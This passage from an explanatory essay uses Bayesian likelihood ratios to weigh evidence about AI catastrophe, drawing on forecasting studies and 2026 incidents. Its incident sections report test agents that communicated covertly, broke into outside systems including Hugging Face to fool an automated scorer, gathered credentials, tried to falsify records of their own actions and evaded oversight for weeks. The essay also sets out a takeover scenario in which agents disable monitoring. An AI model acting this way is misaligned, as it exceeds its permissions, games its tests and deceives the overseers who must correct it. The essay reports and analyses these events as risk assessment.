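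Researchers often report a third number, the *odds ratio*, which is the odds of success with genetic support divided by the odds without it. It is 3.1 in the first row. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* follows Minikel and colleagues' approach and calculates both the odds ratio and relative success. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* gives an odds ratio of 0.73 for genetic support among trials that stopped early, so these trials were less likely to have it.

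Relative success rose to 3.7 when the genetic evidence came from a catalogue of inherited diseases, many of which a fault in one gene can cause. It also rose when researchers were more confident that they had found the right gene. The size of the gene's effect made almost no difference. Genetic support helped least in the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, and most in the second and third, which test whether the drug works. For warnings, this suggests checking how firmly the evidence establishes a cause, and which step of the argument it supports, before giving weight to the size of the predicted effect.

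Minikel and colleagues' figure doesn't show how well a company would do by choosing targets from genetic data, because researchers discovered most of the genetic support after the drug programmes had begun. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* makes the same point about earlier studies of this kind and calls the prospective benefit unclear. King and colleagues tested whether genetic evidence predicted later successes and found that it did for inherited single-gene diseases.

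The figure also covers only drugs that had already reached trials. Most genes with a real connection to type 2 diabetes have not led to a treatment. Four of the 19 genes with single-gene evidence were targets of approved drugs. Broader genetic surveys had linked 217 genes to the disease before 2020, and only one of those was the target of an approved drug without also having single-gene evidence.

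If evidence about AI had a likelihood ratio of 2.9, it would raise a prior of 1/52 to about 5 per cent. That is the ratio for human genetic evidence, which drug companies value as some of the best causal evidence available before a trial. Genes and AI systems have nothing relevant in common, so we can't apply the ratio to AI, but it gives some idea of scale. Anyone who claims a ratio of 50 or 500 for an argument about AI needs to explain why that argument separates true warnings from false ones so much better.

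### Cases that resolve

Forecasters in these fields could measure the value of their evidence because they had many cases with known outcomes. Sales managers had tens of thousands of cases and got each result quickly. Drug developers often wait a decade for a result, but they have thousands of programmes. A volcano may erupt only once in 500 years, so volcanologists use cases from similar volcanoes. They learn within weeks or months how most episodes of unrest end.

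Researchers have no data on a group of civilisations that built superhuman AI, some of which survived. They therefore can't fit a formula to the outcomes, count how often experts wrongly overrule it, or calculate how much more common a piece of evidence is before a catastrophe than before a false alarm. If they use cases from other technologies instead, they again face the dispute over which reference class to use, and they have no equivalent of the geological record to settle it.

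Some parts of the argument can be settled quickly, such as whether a system evades its controls in a test, and an event tree for AI could use those results for its early steps. Suppose good data put the probability of each of three such steps at 80 per cent, which makes the chance of all three about 51 per cent. If the last step, from a system that escapes control to the ruin of civilisation, has a probability of 2 per cent, the overall probability of ruin is about 1 per cent. If the last step's probability is 60 per cent, the overall figure is about 31 per cent. Better data on the first three steps would hardly narrow that range.

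Under Newhall and Hoblitt's rule, a forecast can look no further ahead than the period its data cover, so last week's monitoring can inform a forecast for next week but not for next year. The rule also applies to warnings about AI. Researchers have only a few years of measurements of AI systems that can act on their own, but many of the warnings concern the coming decades.

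## How much evidence separates AI risk sceptics from those who are worried?

Nobody can yet score a forecast about the year 2100, but researchers can ask forecasters what would change their minds. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 11 sceptics about AI risk and 11 people worried about it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project. The psychologist Philip Tetlock co-wrote the report, and his CV of October 2025 lists a later version in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

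Nine of the sceptics were *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and the other two were specialists. In a tournament the Institute ran in 2022, all 11 had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. The organisers started from names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

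Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. The participants argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's views. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

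The two groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4. In a survey at the end, each side could state the other's main arguments much as the other side did, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result.

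### A factor of 208

Bayes' rule turns the remaining gap into an amount of evidence. In odds, the two final medians are

0.12 per cent: 0.0012 / 0.9988 ≈ 0.0012

20 per cent: 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

and 0.25 / 0.0012 ≈ 208. The median sceptic would therefore need new evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 208 to reach the worried group's median. This is on top of everything she had already read and heard, since her 0.12 per cent takes that into account. A ratio of 208 is possible only if no more than 1 in 208 false warnings would come with evidence this good.

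That sounds like a great deal, but a few good findings could supply it. To show how much the sceptics could learn by 2030, Rosenberg and colleagues describe an imaginary sceptic who puts the risk at 1 per cent. She gives some event a 20 per cent chance of happening by 2030. If it happens she will raise her estimate to 3.37 per cent, and if it doesn't she will lower it to 0.41 per cent. The event would multiply her odds by

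(0.0337 / 0.9663) / (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 3.45

She expects the event in about 67 per cent of the futures that end in catastrophe and about 20 per cent of those that don't.

If the median sceptic met five independent findings of this strength, her estimate would rise from 0.12 per cent to 0.41, 1.4, 4.7, 14.6 and then 37 per cent. The fifth finding would take her past the worried group's 20 per cent.

Good news could also close the gap, by lowering the estimates of those who are worried. The report's imaginary worried participant, who starts at 25 per cent, would drop to about 6 per cent after one favourable event that divides the odds by about 5. Three independent events of that strength would take someone from 20 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

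These counts are probably too low. The imaginary sceptic's response is based on the question that would tell each participant the most, and most of the questions would have told them much less. The findings would also overlap. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that if evaluators find power-seeking in AI systems, it is more likely that AI can also write and deploy other AI. Nobody asked the participants how they would react to several findings together, so we don't know how much a second would add to the first. If each finding after the first had a ratio of only 1.5 because of the overlap, the sceptic would need about eleven findings.

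A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12 per cent also can't expect to be persuaded. If she thought there was more than a 0.6 per cent chance that evidence would raise her estimate to 20 per cent, her estimate today would have to be above 0.12 per cent, because 0.6 per cent of 20 per cent is 0.12 per cent. She can therefore say, without contradicting herself, that five findings would change her mind and that she doubts she will ever see them.

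The organisers chose the two groups for their strong disagreement, so the factor of 208 overstates the distance between ordinary specialists and ordinary superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3 per cent chance, only about 8 times the median superforecaster's 0.38 per cent. Even within the 2023 project, the most worried sceptic ended at 2 per cent and the least worried member of the other group at 2.4 per cent.

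### Two starting points

According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. The worried participants started from what happens when a more intelligent species arrives, as when humans spread and large mammals died out on most continents. These starting points are close to the two reference classes that Scott Alexander used to show that a base rate can come out near 0 or near 100 per cent. After eight weeks of discussion, the two groups had not agreed on how to choose between them.

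The two groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence. The worried group was more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. The sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would make them more concerned.

Some of this doubt came from the record of failed warnings. One sceptic, whom the report calls Blake, complained that the worried group spent too much time on theories with little bearing on reality, and added "See: Y2K". Y2K is hard to use as a precedent because nobody knows what the faults would have done if left alone. Stella, one of the worried group, summarised the sceptics' case better. She wrote that arguments for existential risk rely on long reasoning without direct evidence and on vague concepts such as intelligence, and that arguments of this type are often wrong, though neither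 she nor Blake counted how often.

The record of failed warnings can't by itself produce a figure as low as 0.12 per cent. Laplace's rule gives 1.9 per cent after 50 failed warnings, and it would take about 830 to reach 0.12 per cent. The sceptics had other reasons, including how hard it would be to kill everyone, how many things would have to go wrong before 2100 and how likely people are to keep AI under control.

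Wesley, another worried participant, argued that nobody should start out extremely confident, because different reference classes lead to different priors. This is a good objection to the lowest estimates. A sceptic who gave the worried group's outlook a 1 in 50 chance of being right, and accepted its 20 per cent estimate in that case, would end up at about 0.5 per cent instead of 0.12 per cent.

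Readers discussed the burden of proof in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project. One suggested that the worried group relied on long arguments because it had to explain why the future will differ from the past, whereas sceptics could point out that nobody has ever built a technology that could kill everyone. Another accepted this explanation but said it didn't make long arguments more reliable. He thought that an argument that fails to persuade people with good predictive records is probably not good enough to overcome the general rule that long arguments about the future are wrong.

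The first commenter is describing a low prior. The sceptic's estimate already includes it, so she shouldn't discount the argument again by saying that the burden of proof lies with the other side. The second commenter's point is separate evidence, but its strength depends on how well superforecasters judge arguments of this kind. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most research on forecasting skill covers geopolitical questions that resolve within two years.

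A third reader noticed that the sceptics' otherwise accurate summary left out the first argument on the worried group's own list, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. The sceptics had themselves made the opposite claim, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Each side had broken its opponents' expected future into steps and treated its own as the default. Extra steps can make an outcome look less likely than it is, as Newhall and Hoblitt warn in their work on volcanoes.

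### How bad, and how soon

Most of the factor of 208 depends on the severity of the outcome and the date. The participants also gave forecasts for less severe outcomes, and the last column of this table converts each gap into a likelihood ratio in the same way.

| Outcome | Median sceptic | Median worried participant | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 208 |
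| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 47 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 6.5 |
| At least one of the same outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.6 |

The very bad outcomes in the last two rows include extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in how people rate their own lives. The two groups almost agreed on how likely such outcomes are over a thousand years. The sceptics expected AI to displace humans in 2450 as the main force shaping the future, while the worried group expected this in 2045. Yet both groups gave about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at mental work in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields.

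The median sceptic put the chance that most of humanity dies at 1 per cent, which is much closer to the track-record prior of 1.9 per cent than her 0.12 per cent is. Several sceptics objected to being called sceptics because they thought a 1 per cent risk was high. One saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity.

### The finding that would bring them closest

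The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for *cruxes*, events by 2030 that would change people's estimates. They made forecasts on the most promising ones. The one that would do most to reduce disagreement concerned ARC Evals, an organisation now called METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The question was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar group would conclude that leading models can

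- devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help;
- acquire resources effectively;
- avoid being shut down when operating "in the wild".

All three are necessary, so a finding from 2026 that showed only one of them would not be enough. The medians for each group were:

| Forecast | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators reach this conclusion | 1% | 25% |
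| Risk of existential catastrophe if they do | 1.0% | 25% |
| Risk of existential catastrophe if they don't | 0.10% | 22.78% |

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the last row from participants' other answers. If evaluators reached this conclusion, the two medians would be a factor of 33 apart, compared with about 295 if they didn't, and nearly all of the change would be in the sceptics' median. But both groups thought this conclusion unlikely, so most of the expected convergence came from the other result, in which evaluators find nothing and the worried group becomes slightly less worried. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that learning the answer would reduce the disagreement by only about 5 per cent on average, or roughly one percentage point.

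The sceptics' tenfold rise, from 0.10 to 1.0 per cent, is less reliable than it looks. It compares two medians, which may belong to different people. If the finding occurred, Blake's estimate would rise only from 0.20 to 0.22 per cent, and that of another sceptic, Flint, from 1.1 to 1.3 per cent. Those are factors of about 1.1 and 1.2, and at Flint's rate it would take around 30 independent findings to produce a factor of 208. The participants had also spent about ten minutes on a nearly identical question before they spent an hour on this one. In the quick version, the sceptics' median if the finding occurred was 0.25 per cent, a quarter of their later answer.

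A sceptic called James said he would not be alarmed, because the abilities might be barely present, a model that had them might never use them to hurt anybody, and the discovery would probably lead people to improve their safeguards. Among the worried participants, one would raise their estimate by 10 percentage points because dangerous AI would be closer than expected. Others would be a little less worried, since catching such abilities by 2030 would be a sign that somebody is testing well. The evaluators' finding would show that AI systems have the abilities, but people would still disagree about how the world would respond.

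For each group, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether its own peers would change their minds. The sceptics would react most if the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk rose to 5 per cent or more. The worried group would react most if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, but the median sceptic would not react to that at all. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that people would take a change of mind among their peers as a sign of surprising new information. If so, counting both the change of mind and the finding that caused it would count the same evidence twice.

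### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

If evaluators did reach that conclusion by 2030, the sceptics would also have to explain why they had given it a 1 per cent chance when the worried group gave it 25. The Institute's 2022 tournament, which involved 169 superforecasters and specialists in various risks, allows an early test of this kind. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, including four on AI benchmarks. The Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

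| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more than the specialists. The same improvements in language models contributed to all four results, so the results aren't independent. Counted as a single test, they favour the specialists' forecasts by about 2.5 to 1. If they were independent, they would favour them by 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7, or about 65 to 1.

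The 65 shouldn't be set against the 208, because the first comes from comparing two sets of forecasts about test scores and the second is about catastrophe. Fast progress is evidence of catastrophe only if it is more likely in futures that end in catastrophe than in futures that don't. The sceptics of 2023 already gave powerful AI by 2100 a 90 per cent chance. If an existential catastrophe requires powerful AI, becoming certain that such AI will arrive by 2100 would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.12 per cent to only 0.12 / 0.9, or about 0.13 per cent.

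Faster progress matters more if it brings the danger forward. James had argued that general AI is harder to build and further off than experts think, and the test results weaken that argument. The sceptics gave the very bad outcomes in the earlier table a 7.6 per cent chance before 2100 and a further 12 per cent in the century after. Even if rapid progress moved all of that later risk to before 2100, their estimate would rise to about 20 per cent. That would roughly triple the odds, but the groups differ by a factor of 6.5 on that question. The rest of the gap concerns what goals powerful AI would have, whether it could kill everyone and how well people would respond, and a mathematics test score is little evidence about any of these.

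In 2023, before they knew the results, the participants already expected few of the questions about AI's abilities to change their estimates much. If AI solved novel mathematical problems, for instance, the median sceptic would put the risk at 0.12 per cent instead of 0.10, and the worried group's median would be lower than if AI failed to solve them.

The specialists' better AI forecasts may also reflect a general tendency to expect rapid change. That tendency made their forecasts about climate technology less accurate than the superforecasters'. The specialists' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended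 the current trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the participants who were more accurate in the short run were more or less worried about the long run. Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of any of the risks. With only 38 questions, spread over several subjects, the test could easily have missed a weak connection, but the results so far don't show whose estimate for 2100 deserves more trust.

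More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the specialists 9 per cent. Most of the cruxes from the 2023 project will also resolve by 2030. The Institute says it is still an open question how much being right about 2030 should increase trust in a group's estimate for 2100.

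## How far does the evidence about AI in 2026 favour the warnings?

Most of the questions that forecasters chose in 2023 won't resolve until 2030, but we now have evidence that nobody had then. In July 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems that no one had asked them to attack. An *agent* is an AI model that works through a task on its own, for example by writing and running programs. To see how far such incidents support the warning about AI, we can split the warning into four steps:

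1. People build very capable AI systems.
2. These systems pursue aims that their makers did not intend.
3. Human oversight fails to correct them.
4. The result is a catastrophe.

As in the volcanologists' event trees, multiplying the probabilities of the four steps gives the probability that the warning is right. Evidence that bears on only one step can at most make that step certain. If a reader already gave the step a probability of p, the evidence can raise her estimate for the whole warning by at most a factor of 1/p. That limit is 1.11 for a step she thought 90 per cent likely and 10 for one she thought 10 per cent likely.

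Both sides in the 2023 project already gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100, so little remains to be learned about the first step except its date. The latest evidence on timing concerns AI systems that speed up AI research. In November 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which examined how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had assessed the risk from such systems. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold already.

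### What the agents did

In the second week of July, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of AI agents. Each had to break into practice software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, without contacting other agents or using the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that agents also got into parts of OpenAI's own research network. Most of them ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

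Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the answers, so they did not need to steal them. They had also read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer would check how they got each answer. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they got their answers, so the attack did not raise their scores.

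Outsiders have checked what OpenAI's agents did, but not what the company says about its safeguards. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. Because there was so much material, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Among the things they did not examine were how well OpenAI's safeguards work and whether its planned repairs will help (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report wanted investigators to have the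 kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board gets.

Later in July the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs (*Incident Report*, 2026). In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and an OpenAI model took the other two. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and planned an independent review by METR.

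Anthropic has disclosed four more cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the models online. Anthropic then used software to search about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

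### Unintended aims

The agents were told to break into things, so an agent that broke into the wrong thing may only have gone too far in doing its job. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. The security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", after the genies in stories who grant a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

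Some of what happened at OpenAI is harder to explain in this way. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that several agents ended their own runs early, accepting failure, so that the others could learn how the scorer reacted. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the record of their own actions. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they succeeded on a small scale, usually in tests that were easy to notice. Greenblatt adds that their target was the scorer and that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans.

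These agents pursued aims that OpenAI did not intend, but the warning is about systems whose aims last beyond a single task and conflict with human control. METR assessed agents from several companies in February and March 2026. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a digest of the results, no company had found clear evidence of long-term power-seeking in the models it had deployed. Some of the agents in July also read the messages, called the attack unethical and left, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

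We would expect to see incidents like these if AI systems are going to develop lasting aims of their own, but we would expect some of them even if they aren't, because of how the tests worked. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. AISI had misconfigured some of its tasks, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could succeed only by going out of bounds. Misconfiguration can't be the whole explanation, since AISI also saw such behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed. But AI systems have been gaming their tests for years. OpenAI's own example is a boat-racing program from about a decade ago that kept collecting the same rewards and never finished the race.

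### Oversight

OpenAI's oversight failed for about two months. An agent left the first unauthorised message on 12 May. Later that month, one of the company's teams noticed such messages and unauthorised internet access. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. They repaired the system, restarted the tests and lost control again within days. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an internal alarm led OpenAI to investigate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them.

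AISI stopped all its runs within about an hour of an alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general network monitoring, and nobody was watching the agents as they worked. AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on a person being attentive. Anthropic overlooked an incident from January until August because its first search missed the relevant transcripts.

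On the other hand, OpenAI and AISI stopped their agents once they understood what was happening, and both then began tightening their controls. OpenAI isolated the model responsible, delayed some of its training and now requires automatic monitoring of its strongest models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. It says this monitoring would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in. It also says that a model is over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure when it runs with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. These figures are the best evidence that oversight can work, but OpenAI produced them after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and no outsider has confirmed them.

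Successful containment is weak evidence that oversight will keep working. Early incidents involve weaker systems, so people should be able to stop nearly all of them even if oversight will fail once AI systems become much more capable. If the probability of containment is 95 per cent when oversight will later fail and 99 per cent when it will keep working, the likelihood ratio is 0.96, so containment lowers the odds of later failure by only about 4 per cent.

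OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a later model that Reuters reported in September had done badly in internal safety tests. This is also weak evidence for or against the warnings, because the test results are a reason to worry about the model's aims, and the decision to shelve it is a reason to think that the company's checks work.

The slow response in May and June is more informative because it shows what people did when they had a warning sign. In October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said that AI companies were not careful enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes the resignation in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* and notes that Robinson isn't especially worried about extinction. Carelessness at a company makes both the third step and ordinary accidents more likely, and Robinson was mainly worried about the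 accidents.

### One incident, two ratios

How much an incident should change someone's estimate depends on which step it bears on. Take a reader who gives the four steps probabilities of 90, 90, 10 and 25 per cent. She thinks that capable AI is coming and will have unintended aims, but that people will probably correct it. Her estimate for the warning is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.25 ≈ 0.020

or about 2 per cent, close to the track-record prior of 1/52. Suppose she decides that the attack on Hugging Face was eight times as probable if the step it bears on is true as if it is false.

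| The incident bears on | Probability of that step | Probability of the warning | Likelihood ratio for the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended aims | 90% → 98.6% | 2.0% → 2.2% | 1.1 |
| Failure of oversight | 10% → 47% | 2.0% → 9.5% | 5.1 |

In the first row, the incident confirms what she already expected, while in the second it undermines her main reason for not worrying. For a reader who trusted AI systems' aims but had little faith in oversight, these effects would be reversed. Two people can therefore agree about what happened in July and how surprising it was, and still be right to change their estimates by very different amounts.

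A factor of eight is probably too high for oversight. OpenAI and AISI had each weakened or removed the normal protections in their tests, so the incidents are weak evidence of how oversight works when people rely on it. If the attack was only twice as probable in a world where oversight will fail as in one where it will work, the reader's estimate rises to 3.7 per cent and the ratio is just under 2. AISI's and Anthropic's incidents add less than they seem to, because they happened in similar tests and probably share some causes. Even a ratio of 5 would close only a small part of the 208-fold gap between the two groups of forecasters.

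None of the incidents tests the last step, an AI takeover. Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating people knew of six months earlier, the attack on Hugging Face feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She is judging how many agents cooperated, how ambitious they were and how much they tried to hide, not estimating the probability of catastrophe. In her account of how a takeover might follow, agents set up a *rogue deployment*, meaning that they keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge. They disable the company's monitoring, draw in newer and more capable models, and gain control of its work while governments and armies come to depend on those models. A commenter who listed seven ways that AI might take over thought most of them would not be available within six months. Each stage of Cotra's account is possible, but the attack would have looked much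 the same whether or not the later stages can happen.

### What a low rating is worth

Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, the difference between what an AI system aims at and what its makers intended. On 1 September 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the rating from "very low" to "low". The company said recent incidents had made it less certain. Three weeks later, the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

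Anthropic explains the rating in its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers each of the warning's middle steps. It argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting in secret, and that severe, undetected misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. If a model were misaligned in this way, Anthropic thinks people would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The low rating therefore depends heavily on the absence of such misalignment. Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong about this, including that models might recognise tests more often than it believes, or that their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

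METR also reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz says that METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

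A low risk rating for today's models is only weak evidence against the warning, because the warning is about more capable systems that nobody has built yet. Suppose the probability that a careful company would rate its 2026 models as low-risk is 95 per cent if the warning is false and 85 per cent if it is true. The likelihood ratio is then 0.89, which would reduce a 2.0 per cent estimate of the probability that the warning is true to 1.8 per cent. The increase in the rating from "very low" to "low" is slight evidence for the warning.

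Evidence that newer models behave better could count for more, since it suggests that developers are learning to correct unintended aims. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model got the best scores so far on Anthropic's main test of behaviour, which uses thousands of simulated situations, and was much less likely than other recent models to exceed the limits it was given. Anthropic had added impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents to its tests. But this is the developer's own test, and a model that recognised the simulations might behave better in them than elsewhere.

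### Ordinary engineering failures

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can control it with familiar methods such as monitoring, audits and limits on what a system may access. They treat deception by AI models as an engineering problem. On this view, incidents like those of July would happen even in a safe future, because engineers learn what to fix when things go wrong.

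Much of the evidence fits this view. The developers had turned protections off and set tasks with no solution, and in Anthropic's case someone had made a mistake in the setup. One reader of Cotra's essay asked why OpenAI had not run its tests on a machine without an internet connection. But the developers have become less willing to treat this as the full explanation. Mowshowitz quotes a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company told Congress in a letter that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later walked the letter back. OpenAI concluded that its incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop.

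The best-known reply is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that people will get only one attempt at building a superhuman AI, and compare this to launching a space probe, which its designers can test on the ground but can't repair once it is in space. Developers can test and fix an AI many times while it is too weak to escape human control, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this doesn't show the fixes will hold in the first AI strong enough to escape.

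This is a good reply to anyone who is reassured that the July incidents were contained, but it also limits how much Yudkowsky and Soares can infer from the incidents themselves. If good behaviour in weak systems tells us nothing about strong ones, neither does bad behaviour. Suppose the chance of a serious incident by the end of 2026 was 90 per cent if the warning is true and 60 per cent if it is false. An incident then multiplies the odds that the warning is true by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. No incident would have multiplied them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Anyone who counts July as evidence for the warning has to accept that a year without a serious incident would have been evidence against it, and in this example stronger evidence.

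The two views differ more clearly about what should happen next. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, serious incidents should become rarer for a given amount of use as engineers fix the causes. If the warning is right, agents should keep finding ways around the fixes, and the incidents should get worse as the agents improve. Cotra thinks they are getting worse quickly. She says a typical case from early 2026 involved a single agent altering a test or reading a hidden answer file, whereas in July more than a thousand agents worked together. Anthropic's results for Opus 5.5 suggest the opposite trend.

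Counting news reports can't settle this, because people began looking much harder for incidents after July, and OpenAI and Anthropic both published more in the autumn. A consistent record would help. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants the companies to log every case and let independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least review the companies' own investigations. If the companies also recorded how many runs had no incident, others could calculate the incident rate and see whether it was falling.

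### An argument from 1863

In 1863 Samuel Butler, later a novelist, published a letter called *Darwin among the Machines* in a New Zealand newspaper. He argued that people were creating their own successors, and that humans would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. George Eliot wrote a chapter about a similar idea in 1879. Some sceptics conclude that the central argument for catastrophe can't depend on how modern AI works, because it is older than the computer, and so recent technical findings may not be what persuades people.

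The objection concerns why people believe the warning, which doesn't affect the likelihood ratio of an incident. Leonardo da Vinci drew flying machines without understanding aerodynamics, but the Wright brothers still had good evidence from their wind tunnel. The objection is still useful as a test, because each believer can ask what probability she would have given before she knew anything about modern AI. Someone who would have said 5 per cent and now says 95 per cent is claiming that later evidence has a combined likelihood ratio of 361 (19 × 19), and she should be able to identify that evidence. If she would already have said 95 per cent, the July incidents have hardly affected her view, and she shouldn't present them as her reason.

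Technical progress can also justify raising her estimate even if her view of how dangerous AI is hasn't changed. Suppose she thinks that very capable AI has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe whenever it arrives. If recent progress raises the chance that it will arrive by 2050 from 20 to 80 per cent, her estimate of a catastrophe from AI by about that date rises from 6 to 24 per cent. The evidence bears on the first step, and her view of the other three could still rest on arguments as old as Butler's letter.

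Butler's argument was also weaker than the modern one on the most important point, whether losing control of machines would be catastrophic. He expected machines to surpass us but thought they would probably treat us kindly, as people treat their domestic animals, because they would need us to look after them. He still wanted people to destroy every machine. His letter supports the idea that humans could lose control, but it doesn't show that this would end in catastrophe, and the incidents of 2026 don't show that it would either. Optimists have the same difficulty, since the belief that machines will always remain obedient tools is at least as old.

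### Has the evaluators' finding arrived?

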